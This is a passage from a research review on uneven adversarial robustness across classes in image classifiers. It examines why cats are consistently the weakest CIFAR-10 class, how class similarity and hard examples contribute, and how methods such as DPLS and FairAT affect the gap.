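| TRADES | 56.3 | 0.29 | 54.6 | 0.31 |
| MART | 58.2 | 0.26 | 54.3 | 0.32 |
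| HE | 60.7 | 0.25 | 50.4 | 0.38 |

Of the four defences, HE is the most robust and the most even across classes under PGD, but the least robust and least even under Temperature-PGD. Changing the attack from PGD to Temperature-PGD reduced its accuracy on deer from 47.9% to 23.0%, but its accuracy on horses by only 3.6 points. PGD had overestimated the network's robustness, mostly on the weak classes. A claim that one defence is more even across classes than another therefore needs to be tested with a strong attack. Cats are the least robust class under every attack in the study.

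MART has the same problem on a smaller scale. It looks more even across classes than Madry training and TRADES in the PGD column above, but less even in the Temperature-PGD column. This may explain why its PGD result appears to conflict with *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard. *RobustBench* measured robust accuracy by class for many models, using a strong variant of PGD, and found that MART had a larger relative spread than other methods with similar robustness.

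### Which perturbations the model faces

The class ranking can change with the type of perturbation. *RobustBench* reports that classes with higher clean accuracy generally had higher robust accuracy too, except for "deer", whose accuracy dropped sharply under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks. The paper suggests that the features of deer may be especially sensitive to ℓ∞ perturbations.

Benz and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with natural corruptions, such as frost, fog and blur. Cat was the weakest class under adversarial perturbation, but dog was the weakest under most of the corruptions. Under random pixel noise, the network was very accurate on frogs, but it also labelled many pictures from other classes as frogs, so the high accuracy reflects a tendency to guess "frog" more than it reflects robustness on that class.

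A picture of a cat is therefore more vulnerable to some kinds of change than to others, so whether cats are the weakest class depends on both the photographs used and the kind of change made to them.

### The weakest class in 17 leaderboard models

Shah and colleagues did the widest recent check, using 17 CIFAR-10 models from many research groups. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other four. In those four, cat was second weakest, and its score was never more than 0.015 above dog's. In one of them, Rice2020, the two scores were equal to three decimal places. The strongest class varied more. It was automobile in ten models, horse in five and truck in two.

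At least six of the 17 models had extra training data (real pictures or pictures from a generative model), and cat was still the weakest class in all six. The three with extra real pictures have the three highest cat scores in the table, between 0.283 and 0.335, so more data may well raise the cat score.

These figures are per-class scores, not robust accuracies. Li, Chen and Ho (2023) proposed the score in *GREAT Score* as a single number for a whole model, and Shah and colleagues split it by class. It is calculated only from the model's confidence margins, without running an attack or fixing a perturbation radius. Li and colleagues give a theorem that the score's average over generated images is a certified lower bound on the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the model's answer.

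A class may withstand larger perturbations than its score guarantees, and this gap may be bigger for some classes than for others. Ranking classes by these lower bounds therefore doesn't necessarily rank them by true robustness. The formula also ignores how quickly the model's confidence falls when the picture changes. Before recalibration, the rank correlation between these scores and robust accuracy across the 17 models was only 0.66.

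The safest conclusion from the 13-to-4 count is that robust models have the lowest confidence on cats and dogs. That fits what Tian and colleagues found with real attacks, but the count is weaker evidence about robustness than you might expect from the number of models.

On ImageNet, Shah and colleagues found that "viaduct" was the weakest class in three of five models and "cattail", a marsh plant, was the strongest in all five. With 1,000 classes, such agreement is very unlikely to be chance.

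### Exact measurements on MNIST

The best evidence against a fixed ranking of classes comes from *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, by Bosman, Münz and colleagues. They examined three MNIST networks that had standard training and were small enough for formal verification. For a given picture and radius, a verifier either proves that no perturbation within the radius changes the network's prediction or finds one that does. They repeated this at different radii to find the largest safe radius for each picture, usually to within 0.002 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. In about 2% of cases the verifier ran out of time or memory.

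They did this for 100 test pictures and 100 training pictures of each digit, leaving out any that the network already got wrong. They compared the networks digit by digit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same distribution. On test pictures, the safe radii differed significantly for every digit and every pair of networks.

This doesn't show that the ranking of digits changes between networks, because every test can come out significant if one network is more robust on every digit, even when the digits stay in the same order. Overall robust accuracy did differ widely between networks. At radius 0.04, it was 71.9% for one and 40.4% for another. Bosman and colleagues also report that one network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. In that case neither network is more robust on every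 digit, but the digits could still have the same order in both.

Leaving out misclassified pictures also makes the networks harder to compare. One of the three networks was only 82.9% accurate on the digit 8, while the other two were about 97% accurate. Leaving out its errors removes many more hard 8s from that network's results, which can make its 8s look more robust than they are.

The clean accuracies in the same paper are better evidence that the ranking changes. The weakest digit was 8 in one network and 9 in another, while 4 and 9 tied for weakest in the third. The cosine similarities between the three profiles, calculated from the test accuracies, are 0.58, 0.61 and 0.69, close to the 0.64 that Benz and colleagues found for two other MNIST networks.

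Whether the same classes stay weak across networks therefore depends on the dataset. A plausible explanation is that MNIST's digits are all about equally easy, so differences between networks can change their order, whereas CIFAR-10's classes differ enough in difficulty to keep the order similar. None of the three networks was adversarially trained, so the comparison doesn't show whether adversarial training would make the order of the digits more consistent.

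### What agreement between models can prove

Benz and colleagues conclude that the discrepancy "lies in the feature distribution of the dataset", and Shah and colleagues call it an intrinsic property of the data. This is partly right. When classes are of equal size, the usual training objectives and optimisers treat all labels alike. If someone swapped the labels "cat" and "automobile" throughout CIFAR-10 and trained the network again, it would do badly on the pictures labelled "automobile", because those would now be the cats. So when the same class comes last in run after run, something about its pictures must set it apart, such as the resemblance of cats to dogs.

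However, the images may make cats a weak class only under a certain kind of training. A weakness intrinsic to the data would appear under any reasonable training method, and these experiments have tried only a narrow range of methods. *RobustBench* reports that the best entries on its leaderboard at the time were still enhanced variants of PGD training. Seventeen such models are not independent tests, since the usual forms of PGD training and TRADES both minimise an average loss.

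Balestriero and colleagues note that researchers usually choose settings such as weight decay and cropping by average accuracy on held-out pictures, and that the setting that is best on average can be bad for particular classes. If every group selects its models this way, their models may all do poorly on the same classes, and that agreement would partly reflect the shared selection rule. The models are also tested on the same 1,000 cat pictures, so any oddity in that sample affects all of their results.

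A toy example from Nanda and colleagues shows that robustness can be uneven under one classifier and even under another, with the same data. Both classifiers sort the points with 100% accuracy but draw the boundary in different places. With the first boundary, an attacker with a fixed budget can flip 70% of the points in one subgroup and 30% in the other. With the second, the attacker can flip 30% of each. The example has only a handful of points on a plane, and nobody knows whether such an even boundary exists for CIFAR-10. If one does, a hundred networks could all miss it, so their agreement that cats are a weak class would not prove that the data makes the weakness unavoidable.

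A similar ranking of the classes is also poor evidence that the gap between them is a similar size. Cosine similarity doesn't change if every class's distance from the mean doubles. In Tian and colleagues' table, the network with Madry training has a gap of 46.3 points under PGD and 19.4 under the transfer attack, yet the cosine similarity between the two profiles is 0.92. Only the attack changed here, but a change in training that narrowed the gap by as much could leave the similarity just as high. When Benz and colleagues used the same photographs but gave the weaker classes more weight in the loss, the gap narrowed.

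## Does changing the data change which classes are weak?

Changing the other classes in a dataset can turn cat from the weakest class into the strongest, even when the training method stays the same. The clearest evidence comes from two five-class tasks that Lee and colleagues built from CIFAR-10.

### Cats among animals and among vehicles

Lee and colleagues used TRADES at a radius of 8/255 to train two networks. One was trained to classify cats, dogs, deer, horses and birds, and the other to classify the same cat pictures along with airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks. They tested both networks with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong automated attack.

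Cats were no longer weak among the vehicles, so much of their weakness must depend on which other classes the network has to tell them apart from. If the only cause were that their pictures were blurred, mislabelled or hard to make out, they should have stayed weak.

That doesn't fully explain the ranking. In the animal task, every class has to be distinguished from four other animals, so being an animal can't be why cat scored below dog. Cats may be more similar to the other animals than those animals are to each other, or cats may be more varied. Researchers could test this by putting each animal class in turn among the same four vehicles. If cat still scored lower than dog or horse, some of its weakness would not come from its similarity to other animals.

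Lee and colleagues also trained networks on two classes at a time, pairing bird with deer, horse or truck. They chose bird because it had the lower accuracy in most two-class tasks. They chose the other three because accuracy was nearly identical for any two of them paired together, which suggests they are about equally difficult. In a TRADES network, deer lies closest to bird, then horse, then truck.

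As the partner class became less similar to bird, bird's accuracy rose and the gap between the two classes shrank. This held for standard networks on clean images and for TRADES networks under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training and testing also added less to the gap when the classes were less alike, which one would expect if the data and the training method interact.

With only three pairs, there are six possible orders, so chance alone would produce the predicted one about one time in six. The five-class tasks are better evidence because cat's position changed so much.

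### Removing dogs

Tian and colleagues tested the role of neighbouring classes by removing one. Under attack, their PGD-trained network labelled 200 of the cat images in the test set as dogs. After they deleted every dog image from the training set and trained the network again, 119 of those 200 cat images (about 60%) were robust to attack.

That result was not guaranteed, because a picture can lie close to several decision boundaries at once. An attacker who can no longer get a cat classified as "dog" might get it classified as "deer" or "frog" instead. This presumably happened to most of the other 81 cats.

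If the remaining 800 test cats had stayed as they were, 119 extra robust pictures would have raised cat's robust accuracy by about 12 points. That is close to the 11-point gap between cat and deer, the second-weakest class, in the wide network that Tian and colleagues trained with the same method. So removing dogs could bring cat roughly level with deer if deer gained nothing from the removal, but cat would still be far less robust than automobile.

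Some of the 119 might have become robust anyway, because removing any class makes the task a little easier and because two training runs on identical data disagree about some pictures. A fair control would remove trucks instead and count how many of the same 200 cats became robust. Tian and colleagues counted only the pictures that the network had confused with the removed class, so their result is an upper limit on the effect of removing dogs in particular.

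They found similar one-to-one relations between automobile and truck and between airplane and ship. Automobile is still the most robust class even though it has an obvious close neighbour, so having one similar class is evidently not enough to make a class weak. This counts against a simple version of the similarity explanation.

### Where the errors go

Another of Tian and colleagues' networks, trained with TRADES, shows how many other classes cats can be mistaken for. The table gives its predictions for the 1,000 test images of cats, both clean and under the Temperature-PGD attack.

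| The network's answer | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| All four vehicle classes | 42 | 97 |

Under attack, 87% of the wrong answers were other animals. If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine other classes, the share would have been 56%. The attack multiplied the number of errors by two and a half, but the share was almost the same on clean pictures, at 86%. The confusions that weaken cats under attack were therefore largely present without it.

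Under attack, only a third of the misclassified cat images are labeled as dogs. Frog is the second most common wrong label, which few people would expect, so how similar two classes look to people is only a rough guide to whether a network will confuse them.

Confusions also cluster among certain classes in the other datasets Tian and colleagues examined. Their adversarially trained network for SVHN often mistook the digit 6 for 8 and 8 for 6, while the one for STL-10 almost never mistook a dog for a truck. Across all six datasets the confusions were roughly symmetrical, so where attacks often turned one class into another, they often did the reverse.

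Benz and colleagues checked this pattern against the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, which the dataset's makers defined without using a network. Each superclass, such as "people" or "reptiles", contains five of the 100 classes. Most of the network's errors stayed within a superclass, and it hardly ever mistook people for reptiles. Only four of the 99 possible wrong answers for any picture are in its own superclass, so evenly spread errors would fall there about 4% of the time. The network appears to have had standard training, so this is evidence about clean errors.

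The superclasses help predict which classes the network will confuse, but they can't explain which classes are weak. Every class in CIFAR-100 shares its superclass with four others, but Tian and colleagues found a 44-point gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst classes. The animal–vehicle division of CIFAR-10 has a similar limit. When *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divided the ten classes by where easy and hard examples fall, horse was on the easy side with the four vehicles.

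### Why one of two similar classes does worse

Bird is exactly as far from deer as deer is from bird, so in a two-class task, distance alone can't explain why bird does worse than deer. The two classes must also differ in some other way, such as how varied their pictures are. Lee and colleagues' theorem about two classes with bell-shaped distributions assumes that one is more spread out than the other, and shows that the gap in performance widens as the classes move closer together.

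With three or more classes, similarity between classes can by itself make some classes harder than others. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three equally wide bell curves in a row, where the middle class is the hardest because it has a neighbour on each side.

For example, suppose the centres are 4 units apart, each class has a standard deviation of 1, and the decision boundaries lie halfway between centres. Each outer class then has an error of 2.3%, and the middle class, which loses data points on both sides, has an error of 4.6%. If an attacker can move any data point by 1 unit, the errors rise to 15.9% and 31.7%. The middle class still has twice the error of its neighbours, but the gap has grown from 2.3 to 15.9 percentage points.

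Nothing about the training favours the outer classes in this example. The boundaries minimise average error, with or without the attack. The example also matches clean errors on CIFAR-10, where PGD training tripled the gap between cat and automobile errors while their ratio stayed near six.

Cats seem to be in the middle position, since dog, frog, deer and bird are each the predicted class for at least 8% of the attacked test cats. Automobiles may be commonly confused only with trucks. That would explain how a class can have a very close neighbour and still be robust.

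Similarity determines how many pictures lie in disputed territory, but the position of the boundary determines which class loses them. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measured this by asking which classes attract other classes' pictures. For a model f, their Class False Positive Score for class c is

$$\mathrm{CFPS}(c) = \frac{\big|\{x_i : f(x_i)=c,\; y_i\neq c\}\big|}{\big|\{x_i : f(x_i)\neq y_i\}\big|}$$

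This is the share of all the model's errors in which it wrongly answered c. With ten classes the scores average 0.1.

Medi and colleagues calculated the score for several robust CIFAR-10 models. On clean images, airplane and cat had the most false positives. Bird, deer and dog had low accuracy but few false positives. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, deer had the lowest robust accuracy, and the models misclassified more images as cat than as any other class. Targeted attacks also succeeded more often when the target was cat than when it was deer.

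Cat has the lowest robust accuracy in almost every other study, so the result for deer is surprising. These models may predict "cat" more readily, which would make them get more cats right and more deer wrong even if the two classes were as similar as before. Robust accuracy by class would then partly reflect which class a model tends to predict in uncertain cases, and counting only the errors on cat images would not reveal this.

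### Changing the background

The experiments so far add or remove whole classes. Tian and colleagues also changed how similar the classes look without changing the list of classes. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, whose handwritten digits all have the same plain background, so that some pairs of digits, such as 2 and 3, shared a background and others, such as 2 and 5, didn't. They trained and tested on these pictures.

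The backgrounds had almost no effect on accuracy after standard training. After adversarial training, however, the confusions under attack followed the backgrounds completely, so the network confused digits that shared one. On clean pictures, its confusions depended much less on the background.

The researchers assigned the background colours themselves and left the shapes of the digits unchanged, so the new pattern must come from the colours. The experiment also shows that a feature of the data with little effect under standard training can have a large effect under adversarial training and attack.

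This experiment used a perturbation radius of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Tian and colleagues used 0.3 for ordinary MNIST. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any pure black or white pixel mid-grey, which leaves little of a digit's shape to rely on. The experiment therefore probably makes backgrounds seem more important than they are at ordinary radii. Its results also show which digits the network confuses, not which digit is weakest.

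Tian and colleagues also noticed that the most robust cats in CIFAR-10 had plain white backgrounds, so they replaced the background of all 1,000 test cats with white and attacked the same TRADES network without retraining it. Cat's robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while its clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%.

The network also labelled fewer attacked cat images as dogs (136, down from 254) and more as vehicles (155, up from 97). Grass, carpets and other typical surroundings may have made it easier for the attacker to make a cat look like another animal.

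In the same network under the same attack, bird had a robust accuracy of 36.7% and deer 35.6%. Cats on white backgrounds would therefore rank above birds and deer on their original backgrounds, but the comparison isn't fair because white backgrounds might have helped birds and deer just as much.

A white background may also help for a reason unrelated to resemblance. White pixels already have the highest possible value, so an attack that keeps pixels within the normal range, as attacks usually do, can only darken them. This cuts the range of changes the attacker can make to each background pixel by about half. Repeating the test with mid-grey backgrounds would show how much of the 14-point gain comes from removing the scenery.

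### Robust and non-robust features

Benz and colleagues changed the data differently, by separating two kinds of visual features. Robust features still indicate the correct class after a small perturbation. Non-robust features are useful on clean pictures, but a small perturbation can make them point to the wrong class. The researchers used a standard network to generate a dataset with mainly non-robust features, and an adversarially trained network to generate one with mainly robust features. They then trained a new 18-layer residual network on each dataset.

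Both networks had uneven accuracy across classes, including the one that learned mainly robust features. If fragile patterns caused the class gap, it should have disappeared from that network. Benz and colleagues concluded that the robustness of the features has little to do with the gap.

This test is weaker than the ones that change classes or backgrounds, because each new dataset comes from a network that had already learned from the original pictures. A network that classifies cats poorly may well generate poor examples of cats, so the unevenness could have passed to the new network through the generated data. The test also measures accuracy without an attack, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds of feature contribute equally to the gap in robust accuracy.

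### Similarity and variation inside a trained network

Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether similarity or variety better predicts which of the ten classes are weak. They took the features $g(x)$ from a TRADES network, meaning the list of numbers that the network computes for picture x just before its final layer. They averaged these over the $N_c$ pictures of each class to get the class's centre, $\mu_c$. From the centres they calculated each class's average distance to the other classes, $D_c$, and its variance, $\sigma_c^2$:

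$$D_c=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\lVert\mu_c-\mu_k\rVert_2, \qquad \sigma_c^2=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\lVert g(x_{i,c})-\mu_c\rVert_2^2$$

Classes with a smaller average distance to the others tended to have lower robust accuracy, while variance showed no apparent correlation with it. Lee and colleagues concluded that distance matters more than variance in adversarial settings. Medi and colleagues instead emphasize variance, at least for false positives. They suggest cat pictures vary so much that the region the network labels "cat" has a complicated shape, and other pictures can easily end up in that region.

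The two views conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues measured the variance of the network's features, and training tends to reduce that variance within a class because all of its pictures should get the same answer. Photographs of cats could therefore differ enormously and still have ordinary feature variance. Also, with only ten classes, a correlation must be larger than about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate relation with variance could easily go unnoticed.

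A more serious problem with the distance result is that a short distance may be a consequence of low accuracy rather than its cause. Training moves the features of different classes apart so that the final layer can separate them. If a network fails to learn a class for any reason, that class's centre will tend to stay close to the others.

Wrong labels, for instance, would reduce both the distance between classes and the accuracy, as the similarity explanation predicts, even though the classes look no more alike. If half the pictures labelled "cat" were really trucks, the average feature for "cat" would lie about halfway between the real cats and the real trucks, and accuracy on the class would fall sharply.

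Using confusion counts to measure similarity between classes has the same problem. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that errors under an untargeted attack reveal the "inherent semantic distances" between classes. But if confusion defines similarity, the claim that a network confuses similar classes is true by definition.

Zhi and colleagues also offer a better comparison, between the features of a network with standard training and the errors of a separate, adversarially trained network. Their map of the first network's features shows cat near dog, bird and deer, and far from automobile and truck. Under a PGD attack, the second network mostly confused cat, dog, bird, deer and frog. Adversarial training can't have produced the closeness in the map, because the mapped network never trained on adversarial examples, but standard training could have.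 The map is also a two-dimensional picture made with UMAP, which Zhi and colleagues warn can distort the distances between well-separated groups. They compare the map with the confusions by eye.

The studies differ in how far training can influence their measure of similarity:

| Study | Basis for calling classes similar | Can adversarial training affect it? | Can standard training affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
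| Lee and colleagues, class distances | Centres in a TRADES network | Yes | No, but TRADES also trains on clean pictures |
| Zhi and colleagues, feature map | Features in a standard network | No | Yes |
| Benz and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Superclasses chosen by people | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues, five-class tasks | Animals or vehicles | No | No |
| Tian and colleagues, MNIST | Backgrounds chosen by the researchers | No | No |

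The five-class tasks and the MNIST backgrounds are the strongest evidence because they avoid the circularity and involve deliberate changes to the data. The correlation with distance adds detail but would be weak evidence on its own.

Newer methods still measure how close classes are inside the network. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026), which deals with classes of unequal size, calculates class centres from adversarial examples during training. It combines the closeness of those centres with class sizes and counts of which classes the network confuses. This is sensible for a training method, which aims to correct the current network's mistakes whatever their cause. But these measurements can't show whether the pictures or the training put the centres close together.

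### The choice of classes

Which classes are weak depends partly on how people define the classes. If CIFAR-10 had a single class for cats and dogs, the 254 cat pictures that Tian and colleagues' TRADES network classified as dogs under attack would count as correct. Robust accuracy on the cat pictures would rise from 26.2% to 51.6% with no change to the pictures or the network.

The true figure would be lower, because an attacker would stop pushing cats towards "dog" and try other classes. If about 60% of those 254 cats withstood the attack, as in the experiment that removed dogs, robust accuracy on cats would be about 41%. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different networks, but it would put cats above deer and birds.

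*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) merged groups of similar ImageNet classes into broad ones, because adversarial training on the full dataset is much harder. Its "dog" class covers 118 of the original classes, and its "cat" class covers five. After this merging, mistaking one breed of dog for another no longer counts as an error.

Zhi and colleagues make a related point, tracing uneven robustness to classes "as delineated by human cognition", which need not be equally far apart. On this account, part of the gap comes from the combination of the dataset's images and labels. Shah and colleagues describe vulnerability as an intrinsic property of the data, but their results from 17 CIFAR-10 models can't separate the effect of the images from that of the labels, because every model had to sort the same images into the same ten classes.

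## Do hard examples explain weak classes?

A class could be weak because many of its pictures are hard to classify, rather than because it resembles other classes. If many photographs of cats are blurred, oddly posed or wrongly labelled, a network will do badly on cats no matter how different they look from dogs. Hard pictures do cluster in the weak classes, and treating them differently in training can narrow the gap between classes. But difficulty may not be a separate cause, because researchers usually identify hard pictures by checking which ones a network gets wrong.

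### Measures of sample difficulty

Most measures of hardness come from work on standard training, where researchers use them to find mislabelled pictures or shrink a dataset. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) and *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (Pukowski and Osmani, 2025) describe several of the measures below. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

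| Measure | A picture is hard if | Input, besides the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated misclassification | the network often gets it wrong during training | predictions at every epoch |
| Confidence | the correct class gets a low probability | one trained network |
| Average loss | its loss stays high during training | losses at every epoch |
| Area under the margin (AUM) | the correct class rarely leads its strongest rival by much | class scores at every epoch |
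| Forgetting events | the network keeps learning it and then getting it wrong again | predictions at every epoch |
| EL2N | the predicted probabilities are far from the label | a short training run |
| Consistency score | networks that never trained on it get it wrong | many networks, each trained on part of the data |

Pukowski and Osmani use AUM, which averages the margin over T epochs:

$$\mathrm{AUM}(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x)-\max_{i\neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

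Here $z_i^{(t)}(x)$ is the network's score for class i at epoch t, and y is the correct class. A low value means the picture is hard. In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a frog a probability of 49.7% for "frog" and 48.8% for "deer". Confidence alone makes the picture look moderately hard, but the margin of about 1 percentage point shows that the network could barely choose between the two classes. The picture is hard because it resembles another class, so its difficulty is an instance of class similarity.

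### How hard examples are spread across classes

Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, used standard training for small networks on MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). They identified hard pictures in three ways. The first was to find "stragglers", the pictures that the network still misclassifies when the internal features of a class stop drawing together and start to spread out again. The other two used confidence and energy, a score calculated from all the network's outputs.

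On MNIST, the correlation between a class's number of hard pictures and its error rate was 0.95 for stragglers, 0.94 for confidence and 0.91 for energy. It was 0.96 on KMNIST and 0.99 on FashionMNIST. MNIST had about 13 easy pictures for every straggler, but the networks classified 97–98% of easy test pictures correctly and only 18–28% of the hard ones. At these accuracies, a class with 10% hard pictures would have an error rate of about 10%, compared with about 6% for a class with 5%.

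CIFAR-10 has a similar pattern under adversarial training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* ranks the training images by how often a TRADES network misclassified them. The 10,000 easiest and the 10,000 hardest images were both spread very unevenly across the classes. The researchers used these distributions to label airplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck as easy classes, and bird, cat, deer, dog and frog as hard ones. The five easy classes are also the five most robust in the PGD-trained network that Tian and colleagues tested.

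Part of this agreement is true by definition. Let $m_i$ be the share of epochs in which the network misclassifies picture i, $N_c$ the number of training pictures in class c, and $e_c(t)$ the class's training error at epoch t. Then

$$\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\in c} m_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_c(t)$$

A class's average difficulty is the same as its average training error, because both count the same mistakes, the first picture by picture and the second epoch by epoch. Saying that the network does badly on cats because cats are hard would therefore be circular.

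The MNIST correlations are slightly more informative than this, because Pukowski and Lu counted hard pictures instead of averaging their difficulty, and measured class error over 100 training runs. But they still used the same kind of network and the same data to find the hard pictures and measure the errors. The correlation also barely depends on which pictures count as hard. Stragglers overlapped by only 46% with the pictures chosen by energy and 49% with those chosen by confidence, yet all three methods gave correlations above 0.9. To show that hard pictures cause weak classes, researchers have to change the pictures or how the network learns from them.

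### Resampling in standard training

Pukowski and Osmani did this with standard training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They averaged AUM over each class and gave the harder classes more training pictures. The new size of class c is

$$b'_c=a_c+\alpha\,(b_c-a_c)$$

where $a_c$ is the original size, $b_c$ is a size proportional to the class's difficulty and α sets the strength of the change. Easy classes lost their easiest pictures. Hard classes gained duplicates, blends of existing pictures (a method called SMOTE) or new pictures from an image generator.

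Duplicates and blends made little difference. With the hardest generated pictures, the gap in clean accuracy between the average easy class and the average hard class fell from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10, and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy didn't fall. But elsewhere the paper reports reductions of only about 0.5 points and 1 point, so the larger figures may be best cases.

Adding the hardest generated pictures reduced the gap nearly twice as much as adding randomly chosen ones. The class sizes were the same either way, so the extra benefit must come from which pictures were added. This is the most informative comparison, and it is good evidence that the difficulty of individual pictures matters, at least for clean accuracy.

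The method also made the network predict the hard classes more often, which produced more correct answers but also more false alarms. Precision, the share of pictures given a label that really belong to that class, became more uneven across classes.

Vysogorets and colleagues, who also used standard training, found that removing pictures by individual difficulty rarely helped the weakest class, even though most of the methods they tested removed more from the easy classes. Removing pictures at random within each class, and removing more from classes with lower error, worked much better and left a smaller gap between classes than training on the full dataset.

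Their toy model suggests why. Two classes form bell curves centred at −1 and 1, and one is twice as wide as the other. Removing the points nearest each centre takes more from the narrow class, but the best boundary hardly moves because the points near it remain. Removing points at random in the same proportions also thins out the narrow class near the boundary, so the boundary shifts in favour of the wide class.

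This may also explain why duplicates had so little effect for Pukowski and Osmani, whose method removes only the easiest pictures from the easy classes. New hard pictures are more likely to fall near the boundary, where they can move it.

### Hard examples in adversarial training

Hard pictures hurt adversarial training more than standard training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* compares networks trained on only the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 pictures with networks trained on only the 10,000 hardest. The table gives their clean accuracy.

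| Training | Easiest 10,000 only (%) | Hardest 10,000 only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| PGD, radius 2/255 | 75.7 | 45.5 |
| PGD, radius 4/255 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 61.6 | 19.9 |

In standard training, the hard pictures are almost as useful as the easy ones. In adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, the network trained on easy pictures reaches a robust accuracy of 39.6%, while the one trained on hard pictures reaches only 8.7%, which is worse than guessing. The two sets contain different mixes of classes, which may contribute to this gap, but an uneven mix alone didn't ruin standard training.

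The paper explains this with a linear classifier. A picture's influence on training is roughly proportional to 1 − σ(d), where d is its distance from the decision boundary and σ is the logistic function. An attack of size ε reduces that distance to d − ε. With an attack of size 1, the influence of a hard picture at distance 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.50, and that of an easy picture at distance 5 rises from 0.007 to 0.018. The difference between them nearly doubles, but the ratio falls from about 40 to 28. Clean errors also show a wider absolute gap without a wider relative one.

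Training on hard pictures doesn't seem to help a network with new ones. An adversarially trained network could reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest pictures when they were in its training set, but a network trained without them scored 0% on them. Removing the 10,000 hardest pictures from training raised robust accuracy on the test set from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%.

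Such a gain in average accuracy does not necessarily help the weak classes. With TRADES, removing the hardest tenth of the whole dataset raised robust accuracy from 54.1% to 54.6%, but removing the hardest tenth of each class raised it only to 54.2%. Removing from the whole dataset did better under all four measures of difficulty tested, though never by more than half a point. It also removes more pictures from the weak classes, so part of the benefit may come from sacrificing accuracy on those classes.

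### Softer labels for hard examples

The researchers' own method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), keeps the hard pictures but makes their labels less definite. The target probability for the correct class is normally 100%. On CIFAR-10, DPLS lowers this target in proportion to a picture's difficulty, down to 50% for the hardest, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes. The next table gives robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack for the five easy and five hard classes. The easy-class figures for TRADES are calculated from the overall averages.

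| Training | Easy classes (%) | Hard classes (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 67.6 | 36.0 | 31.6 |
| PGD with DPLS | 68.7 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| TRADES | 68.6 | 39.5 | 29.1 |
| TRADES with DPLS | 70.2 | 40.2 | 30.1 |

DPLS raised robust accuracy in both groups. It narrowed the gap by 2.4 points with PGD training but widened it by about 1 point with TRADES, a change small enough to be noise. Even with PGD training, over 90% of the gap remained. Regularising hard pictures this way therefore improves the average fairly reliably, but doesn't reliably make the classes more equal.

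DPLS also worked when the difficulty scores came from networks with standard training. It raised the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy from 51.8% to 52.9% using consistency scores, compared with 54.0% using accumulated misclassification. Some pictures are evidently hard under both kinds of training, so their difficulty doesn't come only from the adversarial run in which DPLS uses the scores.

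### More varied hard examples

*Fairness is essential for robustness* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2025) proposes FairAT, a different way to handle hard pictures in adversarial training. At each epoch, FairAT calculates the loss on every training picture with the network from the previous epoch. It then alters the pictures with the highest losses to make them more varied and combines them with the rest for the next round. In a preliminary test, the alteration was Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the picture.

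FairAT improved robustness on the weakest class much more than DPLS did. The table compares FairAT with ordinary TRADES, at a weight of 6, on robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Average, TRADES (%) | Average, FairAT (%) | Weakest class, TRADES (%) | Weakest class, FairAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 17.3 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 50.8 | 52.6 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
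| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 48.1 | 53.1 | 23.8 | 37.2 |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 45.1 | 50.6 | 21.4 | 36.9 |

In the first row, the weakest class gained 9.4 points and the average gained 0.94. If the same class was weakest both times, the other nine classes didn't change on average. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the weakest class rose only from 1.0% to 1.7%.

FairAT worked about equally well with four different measures for picking out hard pictures, with robust accuracy in the weakest class ranging from 33.0% to 34.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. One of these measures, entropy, is based on how undecided the network is and doesn't use the label. A mislabelled picture that the network confidently assigns to its true class has a high loss but low entropy. Since entropy worked almost as well as loss, FairAT probably doesn't depend much on finding mislabelled pictures.

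These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing hard pictures and how much from choosing pictures of weak classes, because these choices largely overlap. Altering an equal number of random pictures from each class would help separate the two effects.

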